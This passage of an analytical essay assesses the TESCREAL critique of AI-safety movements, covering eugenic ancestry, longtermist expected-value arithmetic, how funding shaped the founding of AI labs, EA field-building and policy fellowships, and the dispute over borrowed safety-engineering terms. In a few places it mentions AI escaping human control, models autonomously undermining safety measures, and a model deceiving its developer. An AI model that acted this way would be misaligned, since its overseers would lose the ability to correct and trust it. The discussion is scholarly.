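| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with the help of free markets. | Max More and Tom Morrow, late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will soon surpass us, and we should help this go well. | The word dates from 1991. |
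| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better; many members then conclude that AI matters most. | The forum LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
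| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the overriding one. | Oxford, late 2010s |

Some members of these movements expect AGI to bring paradise, and others expect it to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres call these expectations two sides of the same coin. Both depend on AGI being powerful enough to decide humanity's fate, and both give a small group a reason to put itself in charge. Gebru described the attitude as a belief that the same people who will save humanity by designing a godlike AI must also guard against the version that goes wrong. Strong longtermists connect the two expectations even more closely, since they think extinction is so terrible mainly because it would prevent the paradise.

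The two camps have become bitter enemies. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "an apocalypse cult" after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026. Andreessen wants AI developed without restraint, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to shut advanced development down. Torres called this a family dispute, arguing that the two sides disagree about timing and the odds of disaster but both hope for a civilization spread across the galaxies.

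### Ancestry in eugenics

The British scientist Francis Galton began the eugenics movement in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted "desirable" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none, which led to forced sterilization in several countries. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. A second wave followed once genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation.

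Huxley connects the two waves. He became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he popularized the word "transhumanism". Torres describes Huxley's transhumanism as the next step in the same project: if breeding could perfect humanity, technology might produce something better than humanity. Modern transhumanists answer that they want to let people choose enhancements for themselves, without a state deciding who is fit. Torres doubts that this "liberal eugenics" would stay liberal in practice.

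Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenic attitudes survived. They cite messages from 1996 on the extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Nick Bostrom wrote one such message and apologized for it in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, although he thought other developments would make the problem moot. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a metric for scoring people partly by IQ. A former member of the movement said that someone with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points under it.

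This is good evidence that some influential people held or tolerated such views, but poor evidence of how many others did. The historical link to eugenics is also much clearer for transhumanism than for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty and took many of its arguments from the philosopher Peter Singer. Torres replies that Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies. That is a reason to distrust Singer's ethics, but it doesn't make his case for malaria nets a product of eugenics.

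Even if the whole genealogy is correct, it doesn't show whether an advanced AI could escape human control, which depends on how such systems work. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. ProPublica's reporters used regression to show that COMPAS treated Black defendants worse, and nobody thinks Galton's eugenics invalidates their result.

Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* compares the related charge that fear of AI is a secular religion to attacks on climate scientists. Opponents of climate action call those scientists fanatics in much the same terms, even though the planet is warming. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own language about millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian debates over whether people could build God's kingdom on earth. If unwelcome origins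 were enough to refute a position, these would count against Gebru and Torres's.

Ancestry has more bearing on values, because people who inherit a goal may also inherit, without noticing, its assumptions about whose lives are worth improving. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness in AI safety, builds on the TESCREAL paper in this way. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that a utopia advertised for all humanity rests on an idea of "Man" that leaves Black people out. Supporters of a particular plan for the future can check whether this is true of their plan, for instance by asking who chose it and who would bear its burdens.

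The idea of intelligence raises a similar problem. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) review long-standing criticisms of IQ-style measures as racist and ableist, and argue that defining AGI requires deciding which abilities are valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This definition undervalues unpaid care, regardless of who first proposed it.

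### The longtermist calculation

Longtermism bears most directly on the complaint that people who fear extinction belittle present harms, because some longtermists have quantified how many people could live in the future. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital minds living in computer simulations.

Now suppose that a research project lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁴⁰, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 133 times in a row. To find the expected number of lives it saves, a longtermist multiplies the number of lives at stake by the change in probability:

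10⁵⁸ possible people × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ expected lives

About 8 billion people are alive today, so by this reckoning the project is worth more than 100 million times as much as saving all of them.

Torres points out that 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty, a number that is tiny compared with 10⁵⁸. Lifting all of them out of poverty, with certainty, would count for less than the project even if each rescue counted as a whole life saved, and the harm to a defendant from a wrong risk score would be negligible. Bostrom once wrote that the worst disasters of the past were, on this scale, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested in 2019 that people comparing actions could often ignore the effects in "the first 100 (or even 1,000) years". Gebru thinks such reasoning suits billionaires very well, since it allows an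 employer accused of racial discrimination in his factory to believe he has more important things to think about.

The calculation needs several assumptions that a person can reject while still fearing extinction. The largest is the number of future people, which requires digital minds that are conscious, count as people and fill a good part of the universe. If humanity instead stays on Earth at about its present size, with 125 million births a year, for another 800,000 years, there will be 10¹⁴ future people, and a cut of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the risk is worth practically nothing. To match the value of the 8 billion people now alive, a project would then have to lower the risk by about 1 in 12,500, and someone might at least try to argue that it could.

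The calculation also counts a person who never exists as a loss equal to a person who dies. Many people don't believe that. They can still think extinction would be a catastrophe because of the people it would kill, and perhaps because it would end everything those people were trying to pass on.

A moderate longtermist, who considers the far future one key priority among several, may count future people fully and still refuse to let tiny probabilities decide everything. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, says that philosophers in these movements generally treat arguments from such probabilities as paradoxes to solve rather than as advice. This is an insider's account, since Brennan belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist community and *Asterisk* has ties to it. But the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas did publish a paper on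 this problem, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

Nobody could measure a change of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the risk, or even tell whether a project had raised or lowered it. Almost anything might shift the odds by that much, including an audit of court software that made people trust their institutions slightly more, so the arithmetic, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer AI safety to AI ethics.

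Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone this century doesn't need the TESCREAL ideologies to justify trying to prevent it. A policy that lowered that risk by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today. Brennan writes that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon, and that no significant number of people have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders spread their money between present and future people because the cheapest opportunities in each area run out.

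Even so, a wrongful arrest can look small next to 80 million expected deaths. In a CNN interview in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Gebru later recalled that he had called her concerns minuscule. That is harsher than what he said, but he did rank them below his own, and he did so without mentioning trillions of digital people. Refuting the longtermist arithmetic therefore does not remove the comparison that bothers the critics, who still have to dispute how likely the disaster is.

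Some critics also use the word "longtermist" too freely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that longtermist ethics justify sacrifices now for a supposedly better future. One of its examples is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is "a form of murder", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics. His argument is about deaths in our own lifetimes, so it doesn't depend on the welfare of people in the far future, even if he is badly wrong about what AI can do for road safety.

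### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

As evidence that these beliefs drive the race, Gebru gave an account in 2023 of how the leading companies began, in which each alarm about AGI produced another company trying to build it. She said that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, both billionaires within the bundle, funded DeepMind to build AGI and bring about utopia. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then warned of both utopia and apocalypse. When Google bought DeepMind, the same circle panicked and founded OpenAI to save humanity. When Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI, they panicked again and produced the pause letter, and Musk announced a rival company the next day. Meanwhile, people who found OpenAI insufficiently committed to effective altruism had left to found Anthropic, mostly with Sam Bankman-Fried's money.

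The evidence supports most of this account, and strongly supports the first turn of the cycle. Thiel's venture fund and Musk were early investors in DeepMind. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded, and Religion News Service quotes him calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their later lawsuit, Altman wrote that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI launched that December.

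Several details are wrong, however. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about six months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book can't have helped cause that panic. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI but never bought it, though Gebru presented "essentially bought" as her own opinion. Musk registered his company, xAI, in Nevada on March 9, 2023, weeks before the pause letter appeared, and announced it in July, not the day after the letter. The true dates support Gebru's argument better than her version does, because Musk had already set up a competitor when he called for a pause.

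Gebru's account of Anthropic was accurate for 2022 but out of date by the time she gave it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on extinction risk, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that followed in 2022. FTX's money was then most of Anthropic's funding, but by the summer of 2023, investments from Google and others had reduced that to roughly a third. FTX also bought shares, although Gebru spoke of it giving money. After the exchange collapsed, its administrators sold the shares to repay creditors.

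The ties to effective altruism were personal as well as financial. Many of Anthropic's founders had connections to the movement, according to Religion News Service, and left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

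People from these movements helped to found three leading AI companies, partly because they feared who else might build AGI. To say that the movements explain the current race is a larger claim. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, which restates the thesis, Torres writes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". But Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied far more money than Tallinn or Bankman-Fried, and they had the usual commercial reasons. The founders also had ordinary ambitions, such as beating Google. The companies would still have shareholders and competitors even if longtermists abandoned their views.

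Gebru and Torres partly anticipate this objection. They write that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many people working on AGI don't subscribe to them and may not know how close they are to them. An engineer who has never heard of cosmism is therefore not a counterexample. But this also makes the claim difficult to test, because the beliefs of most people in the race no longer count for or against it.

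### Overlap and shared belief

The first detailed objection came from self-described futurists on the left. In June 2023, the sociologist James Hughes, a longtime advocate of social-democratic transhumanism, and the researcher Eli Sennesh published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that Gebru and Torres had assembled a conspiracy theory out of philosophies that contradict one another. Hughes is himself a counterexample, since he shares the extropians' interest in enhancement but rejects their faith in free markets.

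Hughes and Sennesh were still making this argument two years later. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode with both men, lists among its questions why it is wrong to worry about future transhumanism when people need to deal with today's technologies. This question uses the distraction claim against the critics who usually make it.

Brennan's more precise objection is that two people can share assumptions and still disagree about nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out these shared beliefs to an outsider, but misleading when it is used to imply that everyone who accepts one item accepts the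 rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI, give money for malaria nets and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Torres's own account of the acronym's origin supports this objection. The acronym grew out of descriptions of people like Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, worked closely with leading effective altruists and helped found longtermism. A term designed to describe the best-connected people will make the groups around them look more united than they are. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, on reporting about projects and finances, and on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Those sources can show that the leaders knew and paid one another, but finding out what ordinary members believe would take a survey. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) more cautiously calls the seven groups "distinct but overlapping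 communities".

Some of the criticism comes from scholars who share many of Gebru's values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want communities to have a democratic say in what kinds of machine intelligence people build, but they warn that skeptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". People who say they are building AGI don't agree on what it is. Some define it by economic output. A group at Google DeepMind rejected economic value as the sole standard and left out physical tasks, while others would require a robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee. A critic who assumes that they all want to build a godlike machine will overlook those with more modest goals, and may have no useful objection to what they are building.

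Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. He blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's habit of using social media to attack people who disagree with them. Torres replied that the framework was relatively new and that scholars were increasingly using it. Torres also said that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a movement they consider powerful, dangerous and often racist is a good reason to be upset. Growing use shows that other critics find the term helpful, but it doesn't address Lazar's complaint that the term leaves out parts of AI's history.

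Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, and that a longtermist who thought climate change was the greater threat would want to ground airplanes. This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy plays no part. How much a person will give up now to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk depends heavily on whether that person is counting 8 billion lives or 10⁵⁸. Torres left longtermism partly for a reason of this kind. They had read about utopian movements that turned violent and concluded that if the end is paradise, it is hard to say which means are ruled out. Brennan replies that the TESCREAL movements haven't acted on their wildest thought experiments and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Brennan ends the essay by saying that the two sides disagree only about what utopia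 should look like, and that Torres's criticism comes from rejecting technological progress altogether. The claim about utopia fits poorly with the earlier claim that the disagreement is about facts. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, but in their joint paper, Torres and Gebru ask for narrower AI systems rather than an end to AI.

### People outside the movements who fear extinction

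Yoshua Bengio is a difficult case for the argument. Torres remembers that years ago, people in the longtermist community struggled to persuade Bengio and Hinton to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru knew Bengio and says he "was not in that bundle". After he wrote about the danger of rogue AI in May 2023, she said he had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Her evidence was his choice of subject and his citations of people like Bostrom.

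If that is enough for membership, then everyone who fears extinction from AI belongs to the bundle by definition, and the claim that the bundle produces the fear becomes empty. Gebru later suggested that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark. Bengio has given a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was much more capable than he had expected. Both could be true. Longtermists had spent years developing arguments about AI and looking for respected scientists to repeat them, so they plausibly influenced him. But a person can learn of a danger from a longtermist without wanting to colonize space.

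Other people who have warned about AI are further from the TESCREAL ideologies. Alan Turing expected machines to take control decades before the Extropy Institute existed. James Koppel signed the pause letter because he thought even a small chance of wiping out humanity was too much, which doesn't depend on any claim about digital people.

Torres is another example. They told Religion News Service that trying to build the TESCREAL utopia would end in human extinction, and that humans would be "disempowered and eliminated" even if the race for AGI went as well as it could. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres defines extinction more broadly than most safety researchers do, to include the replacement of humans by posthumans. Brennan objects that a person uploaded to a computer, with memories and preferences intact, might not be dead.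 Still, Torres, who co-invented the acronym, and Yudkowsky both want to stop the race for AGI because they think it would end humanity.

### Safety as a shield

The fourth step includes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on any claim about Galton or Bostrom. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. An engineer who builds a program to detect tumors in X-rays can specify what it should do, try it on X-rays from many hospitals and state when doctors should not use it. A developer who promises general intelligence can't write such a specification, because the list of uses has no end. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and conclude that they are unsafe by design. They ask researchers to build well-defined systems instead. Brennan, who mostly discusses Torres's other writings, doesn't respond to this argument.

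A company that uses a general model to screen job applicants can test it for that purpose, and a law can require the test. But such tests protect people only in the uses someone thought to check, and customers keep finding new ones.

DAIR, Gebru's institute, says the AGI movement harms marginalized groups and centralizes power while using the language of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru contrasted OpenAI's announcement of a large team to align superintelligence with the experience of a Kenyan worker who said he lost his family because of his mental state after five months of filtering text for ChatGPT. She also described a student falsely accused of submitting an essay written by AI. OpenAI had released a tool for detecting such text, then withdrew it so quietly that many teachers may not have noticed.

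In these cases, OpenAI talked about saving humanity while treating some people carelessly. To show that the talk protected the company, Gebru and Torres would also need a case in which a regulator, judge or reporter treated it leniently because of its reputation for safety. OpenAI had presented itself as a guardian of humanity since 2015, but *Time* still published what the company paid its contractors in Kenya.

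## How money and the word "safety" changed hands

People gain more from a reputation for safety when they can also decide what "safety" means. Gebru was writing about this before the extinction warnings of 2023. At the end of November 2022, a few weeks after Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt, she published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* in *Wired*. We Count's online library describes the essay as an analysis of how the movement affected the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems.

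Other critics have since made the more specific charge that a well-funded community took over a field's institutions and vocabulary. Grants and job placements can show whether money bought influence over the institutions. Checking whether the meaning of "safety" changed requires comparing how people used the word before and after the alleged takeover.

### How the community grew

By 2022 effective altruists had a lot of money to give. The movement had won over several rich technology founders during the 2010s. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, dedicated billions to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Bankman-Fried founded the FTX Future Fund. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an old guard of effective altruists who live frugally and give mostly to the global poor, and a now-dominant faction with more ambitious plans.

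Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, wondered what so much money would do to a group she had been noticing at AI events for years. She and four colleagues published their answer in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community were gone a year later. FTX collapsed, but the community kept growing.

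Ahmed and her colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They described how this community recruits people and develops its ideas through four channels, which an abstract from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, lists as online community-building, AI forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

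Online community-building includes web forums and career advice. Ahmed and her colleagues illustrated community-building with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective altruism T-shirts who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

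Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. The second kind of estimate has reached the Senate. Hendrix mentioned that at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, Schumer went around the room asking people for their probability of doom, so even a guest who had come to talk about hiring software would have had to answer a question about extinction.

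AI safety papers often circulate within the community before, or instead of, going to a journal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's burdens by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reader replied on Transformer that most participants in MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences. But McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and insularity was among the mistakes they saw in their own community. He also found more opposition to the standard picture of AI takeover than he had expected, so the community is less uniform than the term "epistemic community" suggests.

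Prize competitions pay people to work on the questions a donor cares about. In 2022 the Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Entrants could presumably win by showing that the fund was wrong, but they still had to answer its question. After FTX went bankrupt, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. He said it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid, and suggested that people save their entries for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

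The four channels explain how the community grew, but they don't show that it took anything over. Most academic fields recruit students, publish papers and give prizes, and AI ethics researchers have foundation grants and conferences of their own. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they could not say whether AI safety's methods were unusual or just better funded.

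Ahmed's remarks to Hendrix about disclosure are more damaging. She said some computer science professors took Future Fund money, which released them from teaching, without asking what the donor hoped to achieve. When someone at a talk asked whether the community had rules like those for tobacco-funded research, she answered that it had "a hard opposite". She and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to omit or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. She did not say how many, but where people followed the advice, readers and officials could not take the source of the money into account.

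AI ethics researchers have built their own publishing channels too. Ahmed's study appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors helped review one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had told some contributors, in effect, not to name power. These may have been good reasons to publish separately, but people who fear extinction give similar reasons for publishing on their own forums.

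### Advisers in Washington

In October 2023 *Politico*'s Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article for *Fortune*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro called this influence covert and pointed to the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

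Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" that was taking up. It is a lot of money for this purpose, because congressional offices have small staffs with little knowledge of AI and find it hard to turn down a fellow whose salary is already paid.

Bordelon's reporting shows that people funded by Open Philanthropy were present in AI policy discussions. To show that they took over policymaking, he would need a bill or rule that came out differently because of them. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) examines an AI policy plan that a group of senators released the following May. The plan had a section on guarding against AI risks, but it made headlines for its emphasis on innovation.

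Effective altruists discussed Bordelon's article on their own forum. *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* interpreted the article as suggesting that the fellows might favor the big AI companies or worry about the wrong risks, and made fun of the idea that Open Philanthropy was extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. But a commenter thought the movement did need to talk about its strategy of working from inside the companies, and cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence.

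If Elmore was right, buying access changed the donors, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority gave ground to the farm interests it had brought in. They feared extinction, yet were holding back from a campaign against what they feared. Critics who care about present harms seldom mention this problem with the money.

That December, Bordelon reported that Google and Microsoft were also funding congressional staff who worked on AI. Members of Congress can choose their fellows and ignore their advice, but as long as they rely on outsiders to pay for expertise, they will hear most from whoever can afford to fund fellows. AI ethics groups could do so too if they had the money. There is little evidence on whether the extinction warnings have left them with less of it.

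### What a risk threshold is

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They mean that these groups use established terms from safety engineering, the discipline of preventing fatal accidents in reactors and aircraft, but define them more loosely.

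Safety engineers hold that no useful machine is perfectly safe. People decide how much risk they will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that the machine stays within that limit. A risk *threshold* is the level of exposure above which somebody must act and below which people may accept the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West take their main example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk.

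Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two numbers for the chance that a nuclear plant would kill any one person in a year:

- **Upper bound:** about 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Among a million people exposed to this risk, about 100 would die each year. Starr thought this was close to the risks of everyday living that people normally accept.
- **Design target:** 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Among the same million people, there would be about one death every hundred years. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote says 0.1 deaths per million a year, but 10⁻⁸ works out to 0.01.)

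The target is 10,000 times stricter than the bound because engineers can only estimate a plant's risk from its design, and they may be wrong. Suppose they calculate a risk of 10⁻⁸ but have missed something that makes the plant a thousand times more dangerous. The true risk is then 10⁻⁵, which is still ten times below the upper bound.

Engineers also set thresholds for parts of a system. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of four "safety integrity levels". At level 2, a safety device may fail between 0.1 and 1 percent of the times it is needed. If a chemical plant needs its emergency valve once a year, a level 2 valve should fail no more than about once a century. An inspector can use test records to decide whether the valve qualifies.

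Nobody can find the right threshold by calculation alone. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The number of lost days is the same, but many people would consider the first case worse. Starr therefore thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West's deepest objection is that AI developers now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

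### Safety cases and red-teaming

The table compares the established meanings of three terms with the way AI developers use them, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it.

| Term | Established meaning | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in a particular setting | Making a model pursue the goals people intend, and keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
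| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to find out whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one | Trying to get harmful output from a model, then adjusting its safeguards |

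The difference matters most for safety cases, because regulators often use them to decide whether to approve a system. Traditionally, the threshold comes first and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West found that Google DeepMind's safety framework reversed this order by using a safety case to help set the threshold. Developers also promised to show that a model would not "autonomously" try to "undermine" their safety measures, but they defined neither word and gave no probability, so an inspector could not check the promise.

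Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a general model for safety in the abstract. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for how people will use it, and no certificate exists for vehicles in general. Gebru and Torres made nearly the same argument about "unscoped" systems, but Khlaaf and Myers West base theirs on engineering practice and don't discuss anyone's ideology.

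Developers could reply that a nuclear engineer can look up how often pumps have failed, but nobody has a failure rate for a model that deceives its developer, and a made-up probability would be worse than an honest argument in words. This is a good reason to leave out a number, but a weaker reason to call the result a safety case, since an official who knows the term from nuclear power or aviation may assume that somebody has agreed on a threshold and checked the system against it.

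Khlaaf and Myers West warn that borrowed terms such as "safety case" can mislead officials into approving systems with only "a veneer of safety". They don't name an official who approved a system because a developer used the term, so they explain how the borrowing could help AI companies but don't show that it has.

Khlaaf and Myers West give an example of the harm that the looser meaning of "safety" may have done. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as reliable power plants would. Power plants are reliable largely because engineers worry about safety. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that Vance could dismiss the word so easily because people now associate it with speculation about AI. That same month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If Khlaaf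 and Myers West are right, the word has lost the authority that made it worth borrowing, which hurts AI safety researchers too.

### How settled the engineers' terms were

The engineers agreed less than this history suggests. Starr's subtitle was "A Pragmatic Proposal", and others made different proposals. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon, Nelson and colleagues, 1985) compared the competing criteria and found that many were comprehensive and practicable, but few fully met its other standards, including clarity, defensibility and internal consistency. Limits still vary by industry and country. Water Power Magazine's *Table 3* lists tolerable annual risks of death ranging from 1 in 1,000 at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, to 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands.

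Starr is also an awkward authority for the view that experts should leave thresholds to the public. He had worked to commercialize nuclear power, and in 1981 he was proposing how much risk from nuclear plants the public should accept. Regulators and elected officials had the final say, an important difference from AI companies that write their own frameworks, but the nuclear industry's experts did more than supply estimates.

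Engineers did share the practice of stating a limit that other people could check and dispute, so that part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint is still valid. A critic can tell Ontario Power Generation that 1 in 1,000 is too high, but has no way to judge whether a promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" is strict or lax.

Applying Starr's limits to AI could also support people who warn of extinction. The median machine learning researcher in the survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. Spread evenly over a century, that is a risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for everyone alive, five times Starr's upper bound. Khlaaf and Myers West would reject the 5 percent because they consider existential risks speculative and impossible to verify. But someone who believes the estimate could use Starr's method to argue that companies should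 stop until they can demonstrate a much lower risk.

### Whose work was borrowed

In the dispute over the pause letter, AI ethics researchers said others had misused their work. Khlaaf and Myers West work for an AI ethics institute, but they are defending safety engineering. They object to others borrowing its terms and the trust that engineers earned over decades of keeping reactors and aircraft safe.

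The borrowing of safety engineers' terms is closer to appropriation than to co-optation in the strict sense, because the engineers were not critics of AI companies when it began, although nobody owns a technical term. Some of the exchange was voluntary. In 2022 Khlaaf herself published a method for analyzing the hazards of code-writing models with several researchers from OpenAI, and she and Myers West grant that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of what models can do. In 2025 the safety engineers Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and colleagues published their own approach to safety cases for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge the effort but fault it for lacking concrete thresholds, so engineers themselves disagree about how far their terms can be extended to AI.

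AI ethics researchers object to the word for a different reason. They say many people who use the label "AI safety" treat biased court software and the mistreatment of data workers as outside their field. Wang (2024) shows in *Contesting AI Safety* that both meanings of the word had entered official documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included protection from discrimination under safety, while California's SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

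It isn't clear that anyone took this meaning of "safety" from anyone else. Wang traces the fear of machines dominating people to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Torres, who used to work on AI safety, told Hendrix that the field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". If so, the community accused of taking over AI safety founded it. That community may still have taken the older and broader authority of the word "safety", along with officials' assumption that people who use the word speak for everyone AI might harm.

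### Whether a broader definition would help

An obvious remedy is to let "AI safety" cover every kind of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI systems. The field would then include work on bias, privacy, stolen data and concentrated power. It would also include work on harm to the workers who label data, whom most definitions of AI safety leave out.

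Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that many AI safety researchers already say they accept something like this definition. But those researchers often treat work on bias as marginal. What counts as AI safety affects whom funders support and whom officials consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work more closely together, and both groups to be represented when politicians discuss AI safety.

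In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) draw on published research to argue for a broad field of AI safety. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out people who want safer systems for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures altogether. They searched two academic databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 papers they found. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred image. The least common of their eight types of risk was undesirable behavior, which includes the problem of designing an AI agent that lets people correct it.

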